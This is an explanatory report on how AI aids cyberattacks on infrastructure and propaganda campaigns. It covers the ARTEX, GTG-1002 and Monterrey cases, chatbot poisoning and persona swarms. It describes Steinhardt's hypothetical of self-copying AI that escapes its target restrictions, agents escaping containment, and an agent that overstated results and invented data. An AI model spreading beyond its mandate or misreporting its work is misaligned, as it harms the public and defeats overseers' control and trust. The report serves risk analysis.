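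These attacks can also cause physical harm, even if the attackers have no expert knowledge of power stations. In October 2026 hackers changed the refrigeration controls at French supermarkets, according to Eastern Eye's *AI cyberattacks could cripple UK's hospitals, power stations by 2028*. Some units heated up to more than 50°C, and the shops had to throw food away. Several European countries reported a suspected second wave in November. Whether or not the hackers used AI, supermarket freezers are much easier to understand than substations, and many shops have similar freezers.

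Of the four scenarios, this is the one in which AI could most increase the number of attempts. Conventional automated attacks repeat the same steps against every target and fail wherever the network is set up differently. An AI agent could adapt to each network, which used to require a person. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that the NCSC expects attackers to be using AI by 2028 to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale across critical infrastructure. Richard Horne, the agency's head, blames organisations that have kept obsolete systems running to save money. In his view, AI has made it possible to exploit this neglect on a once unimaginable scale, but has not created new ways to attack these systems.

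A weakness shared by many systems can be more dangerous than separate weaknesses that cause the same average number of failures. Imagine 1,000 small waterworks, each with a 1% chance per year that an intruder stops its pumps. If the attacks are independent, about ten waterworks fail in a typical year, and their neighbours can send engineers and water tankers. Now suppose all 1,000 use the same controller, and there is a 1% chance per year that someone exploits a flaw in it everywhere at once. The average is still ten failures a year, but most years have none, and in about one year in 100 all 1,000 fail together and nobody has tankers to spare. An estimate of expected losses would treat the two cases as equal unless it counted the extra harm from simultaneous failure.

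Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, describes his reasonable worst case as an accidental, runaway attack with an AI component, a "turbo" version of WannaCry or NotPetya. He imagines ambulances turned away, schools unable to pay their bills and shops unable to take payments. He doubts that such an attack would be fully automated. Defenders would probably notice it within hours, since an attack on thousands of networks is hard to hide, and fixing the vulnerability they share would stop the spread. But recovery of machines already damaged could be as slow as it was after the CrowdStrike outage.

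### Could an attack disable computers for good?

The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt describes an extreme hypothetical version of the runaway attack. A government uses an AI system against a large but clearly defined target, much as North Korea attacked Sony Pictures in 2014. The system runs copies of itself on the computers it breaks into, and makes smaller versions for the less powerful ones. Making the system smaller damages the restrictions that keep the attack on its target. Some copies begin to spread to any machine they can reach, so they soon outnumber the others. They infect a large fraction of the world's computers and phones. Because they keep discovering new weaknesses, they also take over every replacement device, and people permanently lose the use of digital technology.

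The scenario begins as misuse but becomes misalignment, because even the attacking government doesn't want this result. It assumes an AI system that is better than humans at hacking, thinks five times as fast and plans at least as well. For each of his four catastrophe scenarios, Steinhardt estimated a 3% to 20% chance that something like it would be possible given such a system. The chance of it happening would be lower, because a system would also have to attempt it and succeed. He considered the cyberattack one of the two most plausible scenarios.

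His own calculations show one difficulty. He assumed, as a deliberately high figure, that one copy working at human speed would need 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> calculations per second, so 2,500 copies would need

2,500 × 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> = 10<sup>18</sup> calculations per second.

Engineers Steinhardt consulted thought that a scattered network of hijacked consumer machines would be about 1,000 times less efficient than specialised hardware. That raises the requirement to 10<sup>21</sup>, about a tenth of his estimate of the world's total computing power at the time. His largest estimate for a hijacked network was just under 10<sup>20</sup>. He suggested that a very capable system might seize more machines, that later models might need less computing power, or that smaller, specialised copies might be enough. But a copy small enough for a phone would still have to get past defenders, barely mentioned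 in the story, who can run full-sized models in data centres.

A security researcher consulted about such an attack was very unsure how far it could spread. Computer security has generally improved since the fastest outbreaks of the past, perhaps enough to make infecting most of the world's machines impossible, but a strong enough attacker might overcome that. The attacker would also need separate weaknesses to exploit in phones, office computers and servers, because they run different software.

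The least convincing part of the scenario is that the loss would be permanent. Engineers could build and repair devices without connecting them to an infected network, and the copies would have to keep finding a way into every new design indefinitely. A global outage lasting weeks would require much less. There is also good evidence that an attack might stray from its target, as NotPetya did without AI and OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

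Steinhardt's vignette requires only one reckless government, but the other scenarios depend on how many people would try, and nobody has good data on that. *Thousands of malicious actors on the future of AI misuse* (Qureshi and Katzke, 2024) is an April Fools' joke presented as a survey of 2,779 villains about their plans for catastrophe. It provides no evidence about attackers, but the joke works because real forecasts rely almost entirely on AI experts and professional forecasters.

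### Can defenders find the flaws first?

A model that can find a software flaw for an attacker can also find it for the software's owner, who has the complete code, can search it before release and doesn't need to hide the search. Once customers install the owner's fix for a flaw, no attacker can use that flaw against them. In August 2026, American researchers used OpenAI and Google models to find flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites. Some of the flaws had gone unnoticed for more than ten years. Developers can give defenders a head start by restricting who may use their strongest models, as Anthropic did with Mythos in April after learning how effectively it found flaws.

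Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, argues in The Straits Times' *Patching in the AI age* that AI is a more "valuable friend" to defenders than to attackers because it lets companies find ten times as many flaws. Observer's *Why Major Technology Systems Keep Experiencing Outages, and What Leaders Should Do* (2026) reports that Microsoft's November 2026 security release addressed 1,235 flaws, up from 63 a year earlier.

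But finding a flaw protects nobody until people install the repair, called a patch, and installation has not sped up as much as discovery. Someone has to decide which patches matter, test them against the organisation's other software and find a time to take the system offline. Few flaws turn out to be urgent. The Straits Times quotes Josh Bressers of the security company VulnCheck, who counted 100,000 publicly disclosed flaws in 2026 and 1,363 that attackers were known to have used, or about 1.4%. A hospital could manage the work if it could identify those flaws in advance, but it can't be sure which of the others attackers will use next, and some attacks go undetected.

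Testing also takes time that the defender may not have. After the CrowdStrike failure, Federal News Network said longer testing was well worth a delay in security updates. Two years later that delay looks riskier, since attackers may begin using some flaws within days of their disclosure, as Observer notes. Defenders have to weigh the risk that a hurried patch breaks the system against the risk of an attack while they test it.

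Installing more patches raises the risk of an outage, even if each patch is very reliable. Suppose, for illustration, that every patch has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of causing an outage. With 63 patches a month, the chance of at least one outage is 1 − 0.999<sup>63</sup>, or about 6%. With 1,235, it is about 71%. The real figures would differ, because no organisation runs every Microsoft product and Microsoft combines many repairs in one update. The example shows only that a risk small enough to ignore at last year's pace may be too large to ignore at this year's.

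American officials used much the same reasoning to explain a series of failures in November 2026. Microsoft's email and meeting services failed for about a day, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped flights nationwide for four hours, and banks and the National Security Agency (NSA) also had problems. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Congress that organisations were patching and upgrading faster because of advances in computing (Matishak, 2026, *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech*). At the same hearing, the FBI's deputy director said his agents had found no sign of malicious activity.

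The evidence linking these outages to hurried patching is strongest for the NSA, whose outage Clayton attributed to maintenance related to PHP. The Transportation Department blamed the FAA's failure on a router that flooded the air traffic control network while a contractor was replacing copper lines with fibre, which is an upgrade, not a security patch. Microsoft blamed a software defect that coincided with a surge in traffic and reduced capacity. Kelly (2026), in *Microsoft 365 outage*, describes the defect as one the company had encountered before. These accounts are preliminary, and officials had earlier given conflicting explanations of the halt to flights. They are better evidence for the general worry that rapid changes cause failures than for the claim that AI-discovered flaws caused this series of outages.

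How long the strain lasts will affect who benefits from AI. Chris Krebs, who once led the US government's cybersecurity agency, expects clearing the backlog of flaws to take "a couple of years", according to Townhall's *Top Intel Official Reveals Real Reason Behind Recent Tech Outages* (2026). If he is right, defenders could end up with much safer software, but attackers with similar models will be able to search the same code in the meantime. Waiting will not help owners of equipment so old that its manufacturer no longer patches it. They will have to replace it or isolate it from networks that attackers could use to reach it.

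## What have attackers done with AI against networks and utilities?

The public record of large AI-assisted cyberattacks begins in 2025, when a criminal directed one AI agent through a series of break-ins. By late 2026, attackers could type an objective into freely available software and have a team of agents pursue it against hundreds of targets. Nearly all the confirmed harm has been data theft. Attackers did not cut off electricity or water in any documented case where AI's role is reasonably clear, although in at least two they looked for ways to reach industrial controls.

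### One criminal and 17 victims

In 2025 a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to steal data from 17 organisations in a month. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the case, drawing on a report by Anthropic, whose threat intelligence team investigated it. The attacker gave the agent some preferences and a cover story. The agent then scanned thousands of remote-access points, broke into networks, collected passwords, wrote malware designed to avoid detection and copied sensitive files. It also wrote a separate ransom note for each victim, with demands of up to $500,000.

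Jackson and colleagues describe the agent as working autonomously, but also say that people remained heavily involved in directing the operation. Congressional Research Service's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks*, a briefing for members of the US Congress, likewise treats the operation as a campaign that a person ran with AI. The agent seems to have supplied most of the skill and labour, while the criminal decided how to use them.

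According to Orange Cyberdefense's extortion counts, reported by Adevărul, the average group attacked about five organisations a month in 2025. This one criminal attacked more than three times as many. The comparison is rough and probably exaggerates how much AI helped, because Anthropic publicised the case for being unusual and Orange Cyberdefense may count incidents differently. Nobody knows how many organisations the same person could have attacked without AI, though for someone with so little skill the number may have been close to zero.

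### GTG-1002 and the missing 10 to 20 percent

Anthropic detected the GTG-1002 espionage campaign in September 2025 and described it publicly in November. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that had attacked about 30 organisations at once, including technology companies and government agencies. The attackers used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to find weaknesses, move through networks and extract data.

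Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, from the AI policy institute IAPS, explains that the agent took over steps that keep human operators busy for hours or days. According to the Congressional Research Service, people reportedly made only strategic decisions, such as which organisations to attack and whether to take the data.

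If the estimate is a share of working time, the same staff can attack 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 times as many targets when AI does 80% of the work on each, and 10 times as many when it does 90%. But the attackers also had to check the agent's work. If checking took another 10% of the original effort, the gain in the 90% case would fall from tenfold to 1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.1), or fivefold.

Checking was necessary because the agent, Claude, often overstated its findings and occasionally invented data, according to Anthropic's November report. Claude claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. Anthropic called these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks and said that only a small number of the intrusions had succeeded.

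The Congressional Research Service notes that some researchers questioned how successful and how autonomous the campaign was. Critics also complained that Anthropic had not published technical traces, such as the attackers' server addresses, that other companies could have used to look for the same intruders in their own records. Anthropic could see what the attackers asked Claude to do, so its evidence that the campaign took place is fairly strong. Its evidence for the percentage is much weaker, because the figure depends on Anthropic's own judgment of what counted as tactical work and nobody outside the company has been able to check it.

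Other groups soon built similar systems. In June, a witness told the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) about a suspected Chinese group that had used AI agents against Asian technology firms. One agent had a memory system, mapped its target and switched between hacking tools based on its own reasoning.

### The water utility in Monterrey

An attacker came closer to industrial controls in a campaign against several Mexican government organisations in 2025 and 2026. One victim was the water and drainage utility for the Monterrey metropolitan area. The security companies Dragos and Gambit Security investigated the campaign, and WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* summarises their findings.

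The unidentified attacker used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to study the networks, attack passwords, write tools and move between office computers. One of these tools, a 17,000-line program, helped the attacker exploit networks after breaking in. The attacker also revised tools almost in real time during the intrusion.

Claude then found a system connected to the utility's operational technology. According to Dragos, Claude identified it, without being prompted, as a possible critical target, and tried to find a route from the office network to the water systems. The attempt failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker compromised any operational system.

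This partly supports the argument of Dragos's head, Robert Lee, that AI reduces the need for specialised industrial knowledge. The model identified the connected system as significant, so the attacker did not have to. But recognising a gateway is much easier than getting through it, and an intruder who got through would still have had to work out how to disrupt the plant. Dragos also found that the models had not invented any new technique for attacking industrial systems, but had sped up the use of methods that were already public.

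Rahul Powar, who runs the security company Red Sift, said the case showed that people with little expertise could target critical infrastructure within weeks. He is right about targeting, but the case does not show whether the attacker could have disrupted the water supply, or how long that would have taken.

### AI-written scripts for industrial controllers

On 19 August 2026 five US agencies warned that attackers were using AI against programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that operate pumps, valves and factory machinery. The warning, NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), concerned widely used Siemens controllers. The main targets were in manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and commercial buildings.

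The attackers searched for controllers that were exposed to the internet or poorly protected. They used AI to write scripts that exploited known weaknesses, and disguised the scripts as ordinary monitoring software. The scripts could read and change a controller's settings. The agencies judged that the attackers were probably studying the sites and refining their methods to prepare for later disruption.

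The agencies listed possible consequences, from damaged equipment to injured workers, but did not report that any had occurred. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, a research centre at George Mason University, accurately summarised the activity as mostly reconnaissance, development and testing rather than confirmed destructive attacks. TechRadar's *Hackers are using “evolved” capabilities in AI-generated malware* claimed in its headline that hackers were hitting infrastructure "at an unprecedented scale", but the agencies gave no number of affected sites to support this.

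Five agencies backed the warning, so there is good reason to believe the activity was real. The evidence about AI's contribution is weaker. The agencies wrote that AI dramatically reduces the expertise and time needed to develop such tools, but they did not explain how they knew AI had written the scripts or estimate how much time it had saved. The advisory still describes a more serious danger than the Monterrey case in one respect, because an attacker who can reach a controller directly from the internet does not have to find a route through an office network first.

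### ARTEX

The next major warning concerned ARTEX, open-source penetration testing software that anyone could download. In penetration testing, security professionals attack a network with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. According to Shivam's *ARTEX explained*, an operator types a target and an objective in ordinary language. ARTEX then divides the objective into smaller tasks and assigns them to specialised agents, which use existing security tools and choose their next steps based on the results. The operator can watch on a dashboard and intervene.

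ARTEX has no AI model of its own, so users connect it to one from a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Its author, a Chinese engineer, released it in July 2026, and attackers were using it by August. The author withdrew it on 8 October after reports of abuse and denied involvement in the attacks. By then, users had copied the project more than 12,000 times, according to Freedom Bunker's *Chinese-Built AI Hacking Machine Lets Any Idiot Infiltrate Systems* (2026).

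The FBI issued an alert on 13 November. Legal 500's *FBI Warns Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks Operating At “Machine Speed”* (2026) reports that some intruders had gone from first targeting an organisation to obtaining privileged access, meaning the powers of an administrator, in under three hours. The FBI also warned that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical skill attack many organisations simultaneously. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* brings together the main known campaigns:

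| Attacker | Who provided the information | Targets | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state | FBI, Microsoft and the security company Huntress | More than 2,250 customer environments reached through ConnectWise Cloud Backup | At least 162 compromised |
| A Chinese-speaking attacker, who also used Claude Code agents | FBI and others | Three South Korean banks | Personal data of about 67,000 people exposed |
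| A South Korean gang | South Korean police, who arrested seven suspects | More than 90 organisations | About 8.2 million records stolen, mostly with ARTEX |
| Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group | The security company CrowdStrike | More than 200 organisations in 14 countries | At least nine compromised |

Published accounts differ on the size of two of these campaigns. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* states that the ConnectWise attack "enabled access" to more than 2,250 customers, while Legal 500 and iAfrica describe attempts. Huntress identified about one-fourteenth that number of compromises. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* says that Vapor Panda breached about 140 targets in 11 days, whereas iAfrica gives at least nine successful intrusions. The lower figures are safer estimates of confirmed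 harm, though both are minimums.

The number of ARTEX installations is an even poorer measure of attacks. Researchers at the security company Check Point found 2,557 systems that had hosted an ARTEX dashboard, 1,608 of them publicly accessible. Some may have belonged to legitimate testers, but the count also missed installations behind firewalls, and one installation can be used to attack hundreds of organisations.

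Amazon learned more about individual operations from decoy systems that recorded ARTEX agents between 3 October and 5 November. The Vanguard USA reports that the largest campaign stole the digital keys that customers use to pay for AI models. The attackers used those keys to run agents that searched for more keys, so the victims paid for the attack. Running many agents for days would otherwise be expensive, so using stolen keys removes one limit on the number of attempts.

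All these campaigns involved theft or espionage rather than disruption, though attackers could later use the same access for sabotage. The FBI named energy and healthcare among the affected sectors, but the published cases include no power cut or hospital closure caused by ARTEX.

### Faster attacks with familiar methods

Google's threat intelligence reports record a similar move towards automation. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) described malware that used AI to change its behaviour while running. In February 2026, the group reported that attackers had become more productive at researching targets, deceiving people and writing malware. In May, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced that, for the first time, an attacker had a program, probably developed with AI, that exploited a flaw unknown to the software's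 maker. The attacker planned to use it widely, but Google believes its discovery may have prevented this.

Researchers found a system called exploit_agent on an exposed server. It was the main new case in the 16 November 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, subtitled "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold". According to Coin Insider's *Google Warns of Increasingly Autonomous AI-Powered Cyberattacks*, the system used several AI models to examine software updates, identify the flaws they repaired, and write and carry out attacks on those flaws, with no human help in these stages. Its operators were apparently interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

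This was the first time Google had seen attackers fully automate both the discovery and the exploitation of flaws. Google distinguished it from an attack in which AI handles every stage. The case still matters to defenders who rely on patches, because attackers can now use each patch to find the flaw it repairs. ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026) reports that an attack can come within hours of a patch.

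Google also saw other groups using or testing frameworks similar to ARTEX, including criminals seeking money and suspected Chinese spy groups, one of which was building its own tool. Yet most attackers still used stolen passwords or known flaws that victims had not fixed. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, said in Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* that attackers were mostly exploiting these old weaknesses much faster and on a much larger scale.

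The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) reached the same conclusion in an alert on 30 November. It had responded to "numerous incidents" involving such frameworks at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organisations. CISA said the tools increase the number of organisations attacked and the variety of routes attackers try. MeriTalk, a government technology publication, quotes CISA's judgment that they do not change attackers' techniques or the vulnerabilities they target. CISA did not say how many incidents it had handled or how much damage they had done.

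CISA's statement concerns agentic frameworks, so it does not rule out the new flaw in Google's May case. It explains why officials mostly recommended familiar defences, such as installing patches, limiting what outsiders can reach and dividing networks into separate parts. Faster attacks make those defences more important because there is less time to respond after they fail. Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, points out in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) that an alert may arrive in seconds while the decision to shut down a production system can still take an hour.

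For now, this speed makes attackers easier to detect, because their agents probe many systems in quick succession and leave traces that defenders can recognise. Ireland's cybersecurity agency therefore recommends decoys, which fast-moving agents are likely to touch. Google expects the tools to improve, so defenders may not keep this advantage for long.

Charl van der Walt found that none of the extortion incidents his team analysed was fully automated, which tempers the more dramatic descriptions. This is compatible with the other reports, because people chose the targets in GTG-1002 and Google found full automation only in some stages. His team's latest count also ended in September, before many of the known ARTEX attacks. The finding shows that extortion could grow rapidly without full automation.

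### Which attacks on infrastructure involved AI?

The clearest physical disruptions of 2026 may not have involved AI. CSO Online's *Iran‑linked PLC attacks cause real‑world disruption at critical US infra sites* (2026) reported in April that hackers affiliated with Iran had compromised controllers at American water, energy and government facilities, in attacks under way since at least March. Like the activity in the August advisory, the attacks exploited controllers exposed to the internet, but these controllers came from a different manufacturer and the report did not mention AI.

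In July an attack affected the operational technology of 30 community water systems in Minnesota, with signs of Iranian involvement. TechRadar covered the attack in the same article as the AI-written scripts for Siemens controllers, but did not report that the attackers had used those scripts or any other AI tool. Readers could easily conflate the two stories, but nobody has documented the use of AI in the Minnesota attack.

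The French supermarket attack in October is more disputed. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said Iran had used "a Chinese model" to disable the refrigeration. Freedom Bunker reports that he offered no evidence for the model's involvement and that Chinese state media denied it. Bessent was campaigning against Chinese AI models at the time. His statement might be based on secret intelligence, but without public evidence the attack should not count as a documented case of AI-assisted disruption.

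Attackers may have used AI in all three cases without investigators noticing or reporting it. For example, an attacker could use a model to read an equipment manual without leaving any sign of this on the victim's network. But AI use is currently best documented in attacks that had no physical effect, and investigators have not established that AI played a role in the attacks with the clearest physical effects. Counting both groups together would overstate what AI has been shown to do.

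### Uplift and the missing cases

Of the ways AI might help attackers, the evidence is strongest for an increase in the volume of attacks. One unskilled criminal attacked 17 organisations in a month, and the seven suspects in South Korea had more than 90 victims. CISA and Google both observed greater speed and scale across many incidents. None of these reports comes from a controlled comparison, but they are unlikely to all be wrong about the direction of the effect.

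There is less evidence that AI makes each attempt more likely to succeed. The 162 known compromises in the ConnectWise campaign are about 7% of the 2,250 attempted sign-ins, but Huntress may have seen only some of the victims. Even an accurate success rate would reveal little about AI's effect unless it could be compared with the rate similar attackers achieve by older methods. AI could also lower the average success rate while increasing total harm, if failed attempts take so little effort that attackers no longer need to choose targets carefully.

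Attackers seem to be turning to neglected targets as well as larger or better-defended ones. The FBI found ARTEX particularly effective against overlooked systems such as supplier portals and old services. Roth argues that skilled human attackers used to concentrate on valuable organisations because their time was scarce, and that agents can now give everyone else the same close attention. Small utilities may therefore lose the protection of obscurity. They can also provide a route into larger organisations that trust them.

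Technical skill may matter less to attackers than it used to. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that the most dangerous users now stood out for how well they orchestrated the AI's work rather than for their technical ability. But the study covers only Claude users whom Anthropic caught, so it might miss an attacker who divided a task among several companies' models or behaved like an ordinary programmer.

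NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* reports that, in the ARTEX investigation, Chinese models were the most common on attacker-controlled installations. DeepSeek's cheap Flash models dominated, partly because they showed no observable safeguards when users described an attack as penetration testing. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI would see those requests, so their reports can give a poor picture of attackers in general even if they are accurate about their own users.

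Uneven detection introduces another bias. Suppose attackers carry out 100 intrusions with noisy AI agents and 100 by quieter methods without AI. If defenders discover 60% of the first group and 20% of the second, they will find 60 AI-assisted intrusions and 20 others. AI would appear to be involved in three-quarters of all intrusions when the true share is half. AI's role can also be underestimated, because investigators will miss AI that only helped an attacker write an email or understand a manual.

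The most capable states may be almost absent from the public record. Security researcher Marcus Hutchins told the Financial Times that China, Russia and the United States spend much of their effort building capabilities for future use, according to Adevărul. Outsiders see only the capabilities these states use. A lack of AI-assisted blackouts is therefore better evidence of what attackers have chosen to do so far than of what the strongest could do in a war.

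Failed attacks are missing too, unless a company investigates one as thoroughly as Dragos did in Monterrey. Without them, nobody can calculate how often AI-assisted attackers succeed. The published total also depends on which incidents the compiler includes. *The Agentic AI threat cluster*, from the security company Tenable, lists seven between November 2025 and August 2026, including a campaign in Taiwan and a database extortion operation called JADEPUFFER. But its criteria also cover cases where AI systems escaped containment, which is a different problem from misuse.

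## How is AI used to sow division, and how far do the campaigns reach?

Influence operators have adopted AI as readily as hackers have, but with less success. In 2025 and 2026, investigators found them using language models to invent journalists, script videos, stage arguments between their own accounts in comment sections, and write staff appraisals. Few of the posts reached many real people, and those that did usually spread because someone with an existing audience shared them.

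### The work behind an operation

In the earlier example of a town arguing about its coal plant, an operator who wants to turn residents against each other has to choose a grievance, make content about it, run false personas that post the content, get it in front of residents, and adjust to their response. AI reduces the effort needed for some of these tasks much more than for others.

Some campaigns use AI to research which grievances to exploit. In 2025 a Philippine marketing company had ChatGPT analyse posts about President Ferdinand Marcos and propose themes for replies, according to the June edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). Drozdiak (2026), in *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation*, reports that American adversaries have also used ChatGPT and Claude to plan large propaganda campaigns. AI probably saves a modest amount of effort,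 because a quarrel worth exploiting is usually public already. One network, apparently Chinese, asked ChatGPT for niche forums and lists of common Tibetan names, and got much the same answers a search engine would have given. The October edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) concluded that the network had gained convenience but not necessarily capability.

AI saves far more on making content, and it lets a team publish in a language that none of its members reads well. Stop News, an operation that OpenAI traced to Russia, gave ChatGPT long Russian texts and asked for short video scripts. For its most elaborate videos, it split each script into two-sentence pieces, asked ChatGPT to describe a scene for each piece, apparently for use in another company's video generator, and then had ChatGPT translate the whole script into French. A caption in one finished video had a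 grammatical mistake that wasn't in ChatGPT's translation, so OpenAI suspected that nobody with good French had proofread the video.

A model can also give a false persona a name, a biography and a distinctive way of writing. An operator still has to register or buy the account, keep it active and hide it from the platform. In Sneer Review, an operation that probably originated in China, an account with a Korean name commented in Urdu. The same operators had ChatGPT draft a performance review of their work, which included logging into every account to check its activity.

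AI has helped operators least with distribution. The platform decides who sees a post, and a new account without followers has almost no audience. Operators try to get around this by replying under popular posts, having their accounts share each other's material, or paying people who have followers.

Operators can now adapt their campaigns more easily in some respects. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook engineer and critic of the company, points out in The Standard (2026) that they can keep altering a post slightly until some version gets past the moderators. Before Hungary's 2026 election, TikTok repeatedly removed accounts from a network that spread AI-generated videos, but new profiles kept replacing them (European Digital Media Observatory, *Orban has been defeated but what comes next*). It is harder for operators to learn which messages make residents angrier with each other, because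 what they see is likes and replies, many from other fake accounts.

OpenAI had exposed more than 40 abusive networks of all kinds by October 2025, and repeatedly found that they were adding AI to their existing routines. Researchers worry most about scenarios in which AI would change those routines.

### Fabricated news in bulk

Suppose an operator sets up 30 websites that resemble small-town newspapers. Most of their articles are rewritten from real news, which makes the sites look active and respectable. Once a week the operator adds an invented story, for example that the coal plant's owner has paid protesters to attack its opponents, and posts the link from social media accounts. Some residents who follow the link believe the story, while others learn that it was false and trust the real local paper a little less.

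Before language models, filler articles were the expensive part of an influence operation. DCWeekly, a website with ties to Russia that posed as an American news outlet, began automating them with generative AI in 2023. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) compared the site's articles from before and after the change. Afterward, the site published more, and on a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, readers found the AI-assisted articles about as persuasive as the earlier ones.

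This is rare evidence from a real operation rather than a laboratory, and it is good evidence that AI let the operators produce more articles without a loss of quality. However, it comes from a single site, and a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out the effects of other changes the operators made at the same time. A larger output also does not mean a larger readership. Survey participants read the articles because researchers showed them the text, whereas a propagandist has to find readers.

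Some operators exploit the reputation of established news outlets instead of building their own. Doppelgänger, a long-running operation backed by the Russian state, copies the look of these outlets. *One Network, Three Ballots* (2026), by the online threat-tracking company Alethea, describes convincing clones of the French newspaper Le Parisien, the French news magazine Le Point and the Israeli site Walla! News. The operators registered all three web addresses in May 2025 and left them unused for 17 months, until elections approached. A few careful copies may be more useful to a propagandist than thousands of articles on an unknown site.

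### Personas that fake a consensus

People infer what their neighbours think partly from what they see those neighbours write. An operator who controls 500 believable fake residents could therefore make a rare opinion look common without arguing for it. If the fake residents take both sides of the coal-plant dispute and insult each other, real residents may conclude that their opponents have become vicious.

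*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, Science, 2026) describes how such campaigns could be automated. A swarm here is a group of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a common objective while varying what they write, and respond to people with little human supervision. Older networks of automated accounts, or bots, were often easy to detect because they posted identical text at the same moment. Members of a swarm could instead join different groups, talk about football for months and disagree with each other on small matters. They could also test many versions of a message and spread the ones that drew the strongest reaction.

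The article warns of swarms and proposes defences, such as continuous detection and an independent observatory, but it does not report a swarm in operation. The nearest documented cases are much cruder. The Sneer Review operation posted a video smearing a Pakistani activist and then posted comments beneath it. OpenAI saw the operators generate 220 comments, and the video displayed 199, so most of the visible discussion was probably artificial. The operation also produced comments both for and against the closure of the US Agency for International Development. In the Nine—emdash Line operation, one account attacked Hong Kong democracy activists and a second account from the same network replied in their defence.

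People planned and requested these comments, so neither case shows agents running a campaign by themselves. The break-in at Hugging Face is better evidence that large numbers of agents can coordinate, but those agents were attacking computers and did not have to maintain hundreds of believable personas for months in front of suspicious people.

Even a skilful swarm of accounts can't sway residents with a false consensus if they never see the conversation. The research company Graphika found that three China-linked groups of accounts, active on X before the 2026 midterms, drew most of their attention from their own circles, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*.

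### Falsehoods planted for chatbots

An operator can also target chatbots by publishing many articles that make the same false claim and waiting for search engines or AI developers to collect them. A resident who later asks a chatbot about the coal plant may get the claim in a neutral-sounding answer, either because a developer included the articles in the model's training data or because the chatbot found them when it searched the web. The search route is faster, and it should work best for obscure or invented events, since honest publishers will have written nothing about them.

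This would solve much of the distribution problem, because the resident comes to the chatbot. The audience is already large. The Standard cites a survey by a foundation of American political consultants in which one in five voters planned to use AI to research a race on their ballot. Twice as many had already received election information through an AI search summary, although only 1% considered AI their most credible source. Legitimate campaigners are also interested in models' answers. A progressive group launched a service that tracks those answers about candidates and recommends ways to shape them, and a conservative organisation has studied which sources models cite most.

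There is much less evidence that hostile operators have succeeded. Alethea found Doppelgänger's fabricated articles in Google's index and warned that chatbots, especially Elon Musk's Grok, might cite them in answers about the election. Drozdiak reports that officials and researchers also worry that rivals could "groom" chatbots. Neither source documents a voter who received such an answer. Defenders also have an unusual advantage, because a developer that stops its chatbot from using a false source protects every user at once, whereas a moderator has to find each copy of a social media post. Until the developer notices the false source, however, every user is exposed to the error.

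### False explanations for a real failure

When the power fails or a bank's payments stop, people want to know why before anyone can tell them. Someone running an influence campaign can use that time to spread false explanations. Within minutes, a model could write one that blames immigrants, another that blames the government and a third that reports a shortage of cash, each in the style of the group it is meant to frighten. The campaigner does not need to have caused the failure, and so does not need to be able to break into computers. A state that did cause it could prepare the false explanations in advance.

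In one small example, ballot scanners malfunctioned in Westchester County, New York, on election day in November 2026, and influencers and Republican politicians claimed that Democrats were stealing the election. The scanners had an old version of their software, and officials collected the rejected ballots and counted them later, according to the Romanian broadcaster Digi24's *Alegerile intermediare din SUA sub asediul dezinformării*. Mike Lawler, a local Republican congressman, rejected the fraud claim. Nobody has shown that AI or a foreign state played a part. The case shows that the method requires little fabrication, since the claim only attached a false explanation to a real fault.

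An operator can also cause disruption just by sending false messages. On election day in 2024, hoax bomb threats reached polling places in several states and delayed some voting. NPR's *Foreign influence efforts reached a fever pitch during the 2024 elections* (2024) reports that many of the threats appeared to come from Russian email domains, though American officials had not confirmed with high confidence that the Russian government was responsible.

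Propagandists benefit most from partial infrastructure failures. When banks, flights or ballot scanners fail, people are still online and looking for someone to blame, whereas a blackout that also cuts off phones and home internet blocks both the false explanation and the correction. False explanations are harder to identify when officials offer conflicting ones, as they did for the halt to American flights in November 2026.

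### The breakout scale

To compare campaigns, investigators need a measure of how far each one travelled. Ben Nimmo, who later helped write OpenAI's threat reports, proposed one in *The Breakout Scale* (2020). It has six categories:

| Category | How far the operation has spread |
|---|---|
| 1 | It stays on one platform, within the community where the operators first posted it |
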